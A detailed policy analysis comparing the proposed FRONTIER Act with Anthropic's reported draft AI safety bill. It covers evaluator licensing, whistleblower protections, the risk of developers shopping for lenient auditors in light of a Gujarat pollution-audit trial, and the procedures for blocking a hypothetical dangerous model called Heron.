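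Automated AI research means using AI systems to design, train and improve other AI systems. If a model speeds up its developer's research, the developer might build a successor with dangerous biological or hacking skills before preparing safeguards. According to Hashim, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that AI might become able to improve itself without human help in 2027.

Under the Advanced AI Framework, a company would have to measure how well its models automate research, publish a summary and discuss the remaining risk every six months. The report would have to cover a much stronger research model used only internally if that model was substantially riskier than those on sale. Outsiders could then learn about a jump in research ability before it appeared in any product.

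The FRONTIER Act has no such duty. Its quarterly summaries cover internal use, so they would include some of the same activity, but only where the company sees a catastrophic risk. A developer could honestly conclude that a model doing most of its research posed no foreseeable threat of killing 50 people in one incident, and leave it out. The danger might come from what that model helped to build a few months later. A duty to report the ability itself would avoid this problem because it would not depend on the company's forecast. Neither approach would necessarily slow the research down, since both mainly require assessment and disclosure.

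### Whistleblowers

Americans for Responsible Innovation is mostly right to complain that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Section 4(g) does require a confidential channel through which any "member of the public", including an employee, can report a critical safety incident. But the channel covers only incidents, so an engineer who discovered that managers had skipped a test promised in the safety framework could use it only if an incident had followed. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

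Section 4 of the act also does nothing to protect the engineer from dismissal or to stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to keep staff quiet. This is a serious omission because the law relies heavily on companies' own accounts of their work, and employees will often be the first to know that an account is false.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework has all the main whistleblower protections that the House bill lacks. Companies would need internal channels for employees and contractors to anonymously raise concerns about compliance or serious dangers to the public. They could not retaliate against anyone who reported in good faith to the government, or use contracts to prevent such reports.

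It is less clear whether the draft includes these protections. In the thread that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino said that the draft allows states to address whistleblower laws, which would leave room for the protections in California's SB 53, a bill Anthropic endorsed. If the draft only preserves state law and creates no federal right, an engineer in a state without a similar statute would have to rely on whatever protection general employment law offers, even when reporting a breach of a federal safety duty.

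## Who evaluates the developers, and who oversees the evaluators?

Under either bill, most of what the government knew about a model would come from the company that built it, so both bills also provide for outside checks. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator would probably be the only one looking inside a lab on the government's behalf. If the evaluator is careless, or too eager to keep its client, the Commerce Department may never learn that a model is dangerous.

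The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license outside evaluators, approve their methods and remove those who do poor work. Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register with the department and vouch for themselves. Under both bills, a developer could choose and pay its own evaluator.

### Getting and keeping a licence

An organisation that wants an IVO licence must first submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under section 3 of the FRONTIER Act, the applicant must describe in the plan the tests, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's precautions, and how it would keep them up to date as models change. It must also name any subcontractors, give the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work, and explain how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them.

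Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it covers reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on these decisions.

The independence test will be hard to apply. An IVO that earns all its income from the five or so companies in the top tier is not independent of the industry in any ordinary sense, so the Under Secretary will have to decide how much dependence to allow. The act helps by requiring rules that make IVOs disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But section 5, which governs IVOs, does not expressly forbid fees that depend on the result, although section 4 forbids them for the yearly compliance audits. The Under Secretary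 should fix this by regulation.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departs from the plan so far that it can't do its job properly, if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if it breaks its obligations under section 5. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

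This last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing, because doing so may later save its licence. It might also lead to long reports that mention every conceivable problem. Even so, an assessor that warns too often is preferable to one that faces no penalty for staying quiet.

### Reports, replies and second looks

A very large developer must give its IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The IVO's work also covers models the company uses only in-house. The developer can impose confidentiality and security rules, but must tailor them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a restriction materially limits what the IVO can examine, the IVO must disclose that in its report.

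The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. A senior person at the IVO must sign the report and certify that it leaves out nothing material.

Suppose a report recommending better safeguards arrives on 1 March. The developer has 14 days, until 15 March, to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, together with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

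An IVO must file a supplementary report between scheduled ones if new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The report is due within seven days of the IVO reaching that conclusion, and it starts a faster version of the same exchange. The IVO must also refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can order an ad hoc assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check that a developer has made corrections, or follow up on a change in risk, for example after a model escapes.

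However, the IVO cannot order the developer to change anything. Section 5 requires the developer to describe its response to each recommendation but does not expressly require it to follow any of them. A company could reply that it planned to do nothing, receive an opinion calling this inadequate, pass that opinion to the Under Secretary and keep selling the model. If the danger was not imminent, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order either. The act directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which may be enough to solve this problem, but Congress should state the duty in the act itself.

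The House bill shares this weakness with OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI, in which the evaluator also has no power to block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed IVO would be immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed the act and the Under Secretary's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

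Carelessness alone would therefore never be enough to sue an IVO. A company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could not sue either, even if the IVO had knowingly approved worthless safeguards, because the exception does not cover property. The act forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in section 5 apply only to developers, so the main penalty for a dishonest IVO would be losing its licence.

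There is a reasonable argument for some immunity. An IVO with a few dozen employees might assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits also helps keep auditors careful. The act removes most of that fear, so it depends more on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

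An IVO must judge whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Section 2 defines this as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. For the largest companies, an IVO therefore makes this judgment as well as the developer, which partly answers Brad Carson's complaint that the act leaves firms that want to release a model to weigh its benefits against its risks.

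The standard could permit a lot of risk. A model might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people, which averages 1,000 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use, the expected cost is $10 billion a year. The model would still pass if its benefits were worth $20 billion a year. Precautions that were inadequate for a moderately useful model could therefore become adequate, without any improvement, if the model became popular enough.

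Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Anthropic's comparison between blocking models and workplace safety law. Mowshowitz argues that weighing harms against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers, but that frontier AI could lead to mistakes nobody can undo. That reasoning also counts against the FRONTIER Act's definition, because an average is a poor guide when one of the outcomes is permanent.

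A zero-risk standard would be unworkable, because any sufficiently capable model carries some risk, and a useful model may also save lives. In practice, though, IVOs may not be equipped to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. The act requires their plans to describe how they would assess precautions, but not how they would estimate benefits, and it doesn't specify whose benefits count. An IVO staffed by security engineers and biologists would be tempted to accept the developer's forecast of the benefits. Congress could avoid this by setting a maximum level of risk that applies regardless of the benefits.

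### Registration and self-certification

Stanciuc reports that evaluators in Anthropic's draft would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, the same as an IVO. But Hashim writes that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, lets them certify themselves, and would never allow Commerce to set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

Through registration, Commerce would learn who the evaluators were, but not whether they were competent. On this account, a firm with two employees and no experience in biology could register, certify itself and review a model's biological safeguards. Commerce could ignore the firm's report, but apparently could not disqualify the firm for incompetence.

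The draft is also weaker here than the policy proposal it came from. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic suggested that the government publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. Evaluators would certify their independence "as a condition of qualification or licensure", with disclosures about funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. The draft's self-certification may be what remained after Anthropic dropped the licence. Under one of the framework's enforcement options, an agency could also act against a developer whose evaluator lacked sufficient qualifications, independence, time or access to do the job.

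Parts of Anthropic's framework are stronger than the FRONTIER Act. The framework would require every covered developer to hire an evaluator, whereas the Act requires an IVO only for the top tier. A company that earned $3 billion and spent $8 billion on AI over three years would need only a compliance audit under the Act, but an independent review of its risks under the framework. Evaluators would also publish their own reviews, whereas under the Act the developer publishes the IVO's report. They would have to protect confidential information, but would otherwise generally be free to criticise a developer, including its conduct during the review. It is unclear whether the draft kept these parts of the framework.

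### A race to the easiest audit

Bullock predicts that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million, spends three months testing a model and asks for dozens of interviews. Another charges $500,000, spends two weeks reading documents and asks for very little. If both reviews satisfy the law, the developer has a strong commercial reason to choose the second. The first evaluator must then cut its price and its testing or lose the business.

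Under the draft, an evaluator's payment may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire someone else next year, so an evaluator who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the developer.

Developers might sometimes want a strict evaluator. A favourable review from a respected evaluator could reassure customers, investors and insurers, while a review from an unknown firm might look suspicious. This incentive would work best if evaluators published enough of their reasoning for outsiders to judge it. But the developers most likely to want a strict review are those with the fewest problems to hide, so the law has to be effective for developers that don't want one.

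Anthropic itself gave much the same warning in June. The framework describes the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding and most generous evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. According to published accounts, the draft includes none of these safeguards.

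### What happened in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on auditors whom companies choose and pay, though it comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

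Competition had made audits very cheap. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the researchers estimated a proper audit would cost for most plants. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

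- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these visits showed their readings to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a drop of 23 percentage points. The pollution levels they reported were 50 to 70% higher. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

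Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them and someone checked their work. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest people.

This strongly supports Bullock's prediction about Anthropic's draft. The draft would recreate the main features of the old Gujarat system, in which companies selected and paid their private auditors, and it would apparently place fewer controls on who can be an auditor.

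### Would a licence be enough?

The trial also weakens the case for the FRONTIER Act, because Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval and almost a third of audits still contained a false report of compliance. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

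The FRONTIER Act lacks some of these protections. It doesn't limit how long an IVO can work for the same developer, and nothing in section 5 stops a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. The table compares the act and Anthropic's proposals with the four changes in the Gujarat trial.

| Gujarat reform | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic draft, as reported |
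|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the developer chooses | Suggested, especially in high-stakes cases | None reported |
| Payment from a central fund | Not required | Suggested | Developer may pay |
| Independent rechecks | Possible, if the Under Secretary orders them | No regular rechecks, but a government evaluator could add to or replace private ones | None reported |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | No, but public ratings suggested | None reported |

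The House bill has the advantage of giving the government more ways to catch a bad assessor. The Under Secretary examines an IVO's methods before it starts work, can see the unredacted report and supporting material, and can order a second assessment. The threat of decertification does little to deter inaccurate reports if nobody looks for them. Gujarat's regulator trusted the audits so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

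The power to order ad hoc assessments could therefore matter more than the licence. Section 5 does not require the developer's usual IVO to carry them out, so the Under Secretary could probably ask a different one to repeat part of the work. Doing this unannounced for a random fifth of assessments would be much like the Gujarat rechecks. But the act leaves the decision to the Under Secretary, and an official who was short of funding or friendly to the industry might never order a recheck.

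Rechecking an AI assessment is also harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions, where an inspector can measure the same pollutant in the same place and compare the numbers. A second IVO could repeat a test of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice, but it would have no instrument to measure the chance that someone will use that advice to start an epidemic. Two competent IVOs might therefore disagree in good faith. The rule that takes away a licence when verified models prove inadequate has a similar limit, because the clearest proof of inadequacy would be a catastrophe.

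Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. They also tested the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The trial does show that auditors can mislead the regulator on a large scale even when they are certified and could lose their certification. It does not show that licensing is useless, because it never compared licensed auditors with unlicensed ones.

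Congress could improve the FRONTIER Act by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from fees on the largest developers. The fees would be simple to collect because about five companies would owe them. Anthropic has endorsed both ideas in principle, so their absence from its draft is harder to defend.

### The case for licensed competition

King defends the House bill's approach, including the developer's freedom to choose. He argues that Congress should not write today's technical standards into a statute, because they would soon be out of date. Commerce would instead license specialists who keep their own methods current. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a similar approach for AI in 2023, called "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goal and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of reaching it.

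King expects competition to reward good work, since each IVO would build a track record and no developer wants an assessor known for being slow or incompetent. He adds that developers would also avoid an IVO that charged more. That last point supports Bullock's argument as much as King's, because developers would also want speed and a low price from a lenient assessor. Competition therefore improves safety only if the licence sets a minimum standard that no IVO can profitably fall below. King recognises this when he describes the threat of losing the licence as an additional incentive.

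Bullock seems to accept licensed competition as well. He called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King, even though it also lets developers choose their assessors. In Anthropic's draft, he objects to evaluators competing without a minimum standard.

### Who is qualified to do the work?

Anthropic's best argument for a lighter system is that there are too few qualified evaluators to license. Anthropic wrote in June that a mature independent evaluation ecosystem did not yet exist. Until one does, its framework would have developers run their own tests and hire at least one outside evaluator to review the results within six months of enactment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic said governments and industry should meanwhile set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access to models.

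The FRONTIER Act would take much longer to produce its first assessment. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO with room for a client received its licence three months later, existing very large developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029. If no suitable IVO ever obtained a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin.

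Qualified evaluators are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology made the same criticism of OpenAI's proposal, finding that most of what the proposal depends on, including the institutions that assess developers, had yet to be built. King hopes licensing will attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. But many of those engineers may still own shares in their former companies, so strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude some of the people who best understand the models.

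A shortage of IVOs might weaken the race to the bottom at first, because a few busy IVOs would have little need to undercut one another. It would also make them hard to discipline. If only two IVOs had licences, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an assessor, and the Under Secretary might overlook poor work to avoid that. Section 7 at least requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

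Commerce has its own shortage of expertise. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to start a new office and write the rules for safety frameworks and for IVOs, and would then have to judge whether each applicant's methods were good enough. A poorly staffed office could approve plans it did not understand. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already develops tests for advanced models, and King urges Congress to invest heavily in it. But the FRONTIER Act omits the $100 million a year that the June discussion draft included for the centre, and it gives Commerce no dedicated money for overseeing IVOs.

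These problems justify a temporary system more than a permanent one. Congress could require developers to hire registered evaluators within six months, as Anthropic proposed, and require those evaluators to obtain licences within two or three years. Anthropic's framework described a similar path, in which policymakers start with a lighter approach and revisit it as the evaluation field matures. But according to Hashim, the draft would leave Commerce unable to set standards for evaluators even after the field matured.

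## How would the government block a dangerous model?

Under both bills, an outside assessor reports a dangerous model to the Commerce Department but cannot take it off the market. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can order a developer to stop at once and only has to defend the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a federal judge first.

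A hypothetical example shows the difference. In early 2030, one of the largest developers is selling a model called Heron, which earns it $30 billion a year. On 1 March, the developer's outside assessor concludes that Heron can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen and that users can easily get around its safeguards. The developer's own scientists disagree. Both bills list biological weapons as a danger, and in this example the risk is large enough to meet both bills' thresholds.

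### Heron under the FRONTIER Act

The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and no later than 4 March, 72 hours after it reached its conclusion. The Secretary could also act without a referral, based on an incident report or a warning from an employee, which matters for smaller developers because they may have no IVO.

Normally the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and argue its case. The act sets no minimum length for this stage, so a day might be enough. If the danger is too urgent even for that, the Secretary can skip the stage by explaining why in writing. Suppose the Secretary does so and serves a provisional order on 5 March. The order takes effect as soon as it is served and must include a timetable for compliance. This one requires an immediate shutdown, so Heron goes offline that day.

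At this stage, the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk is imminent. The full written finding, with the facts and the main reasons, can wait until the final order. The technical assessment can also wait, and the act requires one only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary could avoid technical assessments by never publishing methods. Congress should make publishing them compulsory.

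The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but doesn't need that official's agreement. The Secretary can therefore overrule the department's AI specialists, whether they want to block a model or leave it alone.

### How far an order reaches

An emergency order can cover a model's development, its deployment and its use inside the company. It can also be much narrower than a shutdown. The Secretary could limit Heron to verified laboratories, or allow sales to resume once the developer installed a specified safeguard.

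Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order covers modified versions of the model, such as versions the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It also covers any later model trained in substantial part on Heron's outputs. Without these rules, the developer could make a small change and release Heron again under another name.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was running the model independently. An order is therefore of little use after the release of a model that anyone can download.

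### The hearing and the deadlines

Heron's developer has until 15 March, ten days after service, to apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application, so by 14 April at the latest. The developer can see everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The act does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules, which use it as the standard for suspending suppliers, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If it means the same here, the Secretary could win without showing that the danger was more likely than not. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the hearing protects better against careless decisions than against those made in bad faith.

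A provisional order expires 45 days after service, which in this case is 19 April, or seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing, whichever comes first. If the developer applied on 6 March and the Secretary ruled on 20 March, the order would end on 27 March unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. A developer that is confident of its case therefore has good reason to apply quickly.

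A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. One issued on 16 April would run until 15 July. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The developer can also fix Heron and apply to have the order lifted. If it installed better safeguards on 10 March and applied, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer has met the order's criteria, or if Heron would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

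The government could also lose its power to block a model by missing these deadlines. Suppose the developer applies for a hearing on the last day and the Secretary, struggling with the volume of technical evidence, takes 36 days to decide instead of 30. The provisional order expires on 19 April, a day before the decision. The Secretary can't then issue a final order, because the act allows one only while a provisional order is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. Heron would go back on sale because the decision was six days late. Congress could prevent this by letting a court briefly extend a provisional order for good cause.

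### What the courts can do about an order

The developer cannot challenge the substance of a provisional order in court. Section 8 bars courts from reviewing or pausing the order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, no court will review it under the act.

The bar has an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. Heron's developer might argue that the government had deprived it of property without due process. Courts have long allowed officials to act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled poultry without one, but the owner could sue afterwards. Under section 8 a developer might never get that chance, which makes the provisional order more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than it needs to be.

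After a final order, the developer can sue in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the lawsuit, and the judge can suspend it only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This is stricter than the usual practice, in which a judge can pause a government decision if the challenger will probably win.

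A wrongful block could therefore last much longer than 45 days. If the Secretary issued a final order on 16 April, the developer sued the next day and the judge ruled in its favour on 15 June, Heron would have been offline for 102 days. Either side could then appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington.

Defying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Heron brings in about $82 million a day, so a fine alone might not stop a determined company. But anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get an injunction by showing a violation, without proving irreparable harm.

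### Heron under Anthropic's draft

The evaluator in Anthropic's draft also has 72 hours to report, but the period may start later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account, in which the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment. An IVO's 72 hours start when it decides that the danger is imminent, even if it has weeks of testing left. If Heron's evaluator recognised the danger on 1 March but finished its assessment on 29 March, its report would not be due until 1 April. It could report earlier, but it might wait if it hopes for more work from the developer.

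If the evaluator instead finishes on 1 March and reports by 4 March, Commerce then has to petition a federal court. Bot Mutiny says this would be the district court in Washington, which would also hear challenges under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim writes that the department must make a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator has said. Cimino described the aim as a court order "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". Both descriptions could be accurate if the evaluator's report can support the department's case but can't replace it. In that case, Commerce would have to test Heron itself, or at least check the evaluator's work, before filing, and it would have to work fast to do this by 11 March.

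Hashim, Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny describe the draft without mentioning a deadline for the judge or a temporary order while the case continues. Ordinary court rules might fill this gap. They let a judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. If those rules applied, Heron could be offline by 12 March, a week later than under the FRONTIER Act. If the draft's own procedure replaced them, Heron could stay on sale for months while experts for both sides gave evidence.

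The table assumes that the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day under the FRONTIER Act, and that Commerce needs a week to prepare its petition under the draft.

| Date in 2030 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | IVO concludes that Heron is an imminent danger | Evaluator finishes its assessment and concludes the same |
| 4 March | Last day for the referral | Last day for the report |
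| 5 March | Secretary serves a provisional order; Heron goes offline | Commerce is preparing its case; Heron stays on sale |
| 11 March | Heron is offline | Commerce petitions the court |
| 12 March | Heron is offline | Heron goes offline if the judge can and does issue a temporary order |
| 14 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide the hearing | No reported deadline for a decision |
| 19 April | Provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it | No reported deadline for a decision |

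It is also unclear whether the court could stop a company from developing Heron further or using it in-house. News reports say the court could block a model's release or use. But Bot Mutiny quotes Politico as saying that the draft bars any other federal body from suspending development, deployment or internal use, so the court's power probably covers all three. If it didn't cover development, the draft would leave no way to stop a dangerous training run.

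Anthropic's support for giving courts a role extends beyond the federal draft. Rozen (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* that on 15 October, the day before the leak, the company told Governor Newsom that officials should be able to seek court orders against the release of models that pose a "serious risk" to the public.

### How sure would the judge have to be?

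Commerce would presumably have the burden of proof under Anthropic's draft, because it would be asking for an order. Cimino acknowledged complaints that the wording made this burden too heavy, but did not say what the standard was. In most civil cases, the party with the burden has to show that its claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose this standard applied and the judge, after hearing the experts, thought there was a 40 percent chance that the evaluator was right about Heron. Commerce would lose, and the model would stay on sale despite a 40 percent chance that it could help a novice start an epidemic. Under the FRONTIER Act's more lenient review, the same judge should uphold a final order that the Secretary had reasonably explained.

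A lot would depend on what Commerce had to prove. Proving that a serious risk exists is easier than proving that an attack will probably happen. If the draft required only proof of a serious risk, a judge could block Heron after finding it more likely than not that Heron created a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster. The bill should say explicitly that proof of a serious risk is enough, since a judge used to deciding what happened in the past might otherwise demand too much certainty about the future.

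According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluators. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the draft's evaluators certify themselves and a judge would have little reason to assume they were competent. The judge wouldn't have to defer to the developer's scientists either, and could appoint a neutral expert, but finding one and waiting for a report takes time. If the draft had better evaluators, Congress could tell judges to give the evaluators' findings substantial weight, which would make cases quicker and more reliable.

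### Does "the public" include the people at risk?

The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Calvin objects that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

On the wording that Hashim quotes, the judge must consider harm that the order would cause to "the public". This covers people who lose something when Heron goes offline, such as patients at a hospital that uses it. It does not cover people whom Heron might kill in an epidemic if there is no order, because the order would not have caused their deaths.

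A better defence of the draft is that the judge would weigh the downsides of an order only after accepting that the model was dangerous, because Commerce must first show a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or huge losses. The list also doesn't appear to forbid judges from considering other harms, and judges normally weigh both sides before granting an injunction.

But the earlier finding would establish only that the risk was above the threshold, whether the model might kill 60 people or 60 million. The judge would then receive detailed evidence about lost revenue and disappointed users, with no instruction to weigh it against the number of lives at stake. A developer's lawyers would argue that Congress had listed the harms that mattered and deliberately left out the number of potential deaths.

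Calvin's objection is therefore sound, but Congress could easily fix the problem by adding a duty to consider the harm that would probably follow from refusing the order, including how severe and reversible it would be.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite gap. Section 8 does not tell the Secretary to consider how a shutdown would harm users, even if hospitals or emergency services depend on the model. A court might still overturn an order as arbitrary if the Secretary had ignored an obvious and serious harm, but the developer could make that argument in court only after a final order. Requiring the Secretary to choose the narrowest restriction that would deal with the danger would protect users without weakening the Secretary's power much.

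### The comparison with workplace safety

Responding to criticism of the blocking procedure, Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He also accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

The workplace rule is section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Suppose a federal inspector finds people working in a deep trench with unsupported walls. The inspector must warn the workers and the employer of the danger and tell them that he or she is recommending court action. The Secretary of Labor can then petition a federal district court, which can stop the work and order the employer to remove the danger. The rule applies when a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death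 or serious physical harm to even one worker, either immediately or before ordinary enforcement could deal with it.

As in Anthropic's draft, a department requests an order and a judge decides whether to grant it. But section 13 expressly allows a temporary restraining order. An order issued without notice lasts at most five days, which gives the employer a prompt chance to respond. Cimino's comparison is a good one if the draft contains a similar provision, and otherwise it identifies something the draft lacks.

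Mowshowitz replies that even for ordinary dangers, the government can in effect stop the work first and argue about it later, with the court as a "fig leaf". He thinks a law on AI should do this openly, because some AI disasters would be permanent, and that developers should be able to challenge an order quickly in court afterwards. He is right about section 13, although "fig leaf" understates the judge's role. A judge who sees no emergency can refuse the order, and an official who expects to face a judge the same day has a reason to prepare properly.

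American law also has precedents for acting without a judge. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can immediately order people out of the affected area. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order resembles this power, although a cabinet secretary would issue it.

A judge can understand a photograph of a collapsing trench in a few minutes, but Heron's case would be harder to decide quickly because it would depend on disputed laboratory tests and forecasts of what criminals might do. A temporary order is therefore more important for AI than for workplaces, since it would keep the model offline while the judge studied the evidence.

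Section 13 also lets workers who might be injured sue to make the Secretary of Labor ask for an order if the Secretary has arbitrarily refused. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act says that the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an order, but gives nobody a way to compel one. A Secretary who was close to Heron's developer could receive the IVO's referral and do nothing. State attorneys general who had opted in could also receive the referral, but they couldn't issue an emergency order themselves.

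### Which mistake is worse?

If the assessor was wrong about Heron, a 45-day shutdown would cost the developer about $3.7 billion in revenue. Users would lose too, although many could switch to another model. A smaller company with one product might not survive, and section 8 gives it no right to compensation.

If the assessor was right and Heron stayed on sale, it might cause an epidemic. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would amount to a loss of $1 trillion. Counting only the lost revenue, a 45-day shutdown would then be worthwhile if it prevented even a 0.37 percent chance of that epidemic, or about 1 in 270. Officials who waited until they were more than 50 percent sure would wait far too long.

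The calculation changes near the bottom of the range. Sixty deaths would be equivalent to $600 million, so a full 45-day shutdown of Heron would cost more than it saved even if the attack was certain. Few people would accept leaving a tool that helps murderers on sale for that reason, but they might sensibly prefer an order that turned off only Heron's help with biology, which could save the same 60 people at a much lower cost. The case for acting before a judge has ruled is strongest for the largest dangers.

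A delay also matters more when what happens in the meantime can't be reversed. If Heron has already been on sale for a year, one more week adds about 2 percent to the time criminals have had to misuse it. But if the developer plans to publish Heron's weights on 8 March, a provisional order on 5 March would prevent the release, while a petition on 11 March would come three days after people around the world had started copying the weights.

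There is also a real risk of abuse, and Anthropic has itself experienced sudden government action. Rozen reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the company to immediately restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and that the Commerce Department later lifted the order. According to Bot Mutiny, Politico described the decision as resulting from a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives.

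Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He writes that the government already blocks models before arguing its case, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology, so a formal procedure would be an improvement. This is persuasive, because section 8 would require the Secretary to state the reasons for an order and to send Congress a copy within three days, and the order would expire without a proper finding.

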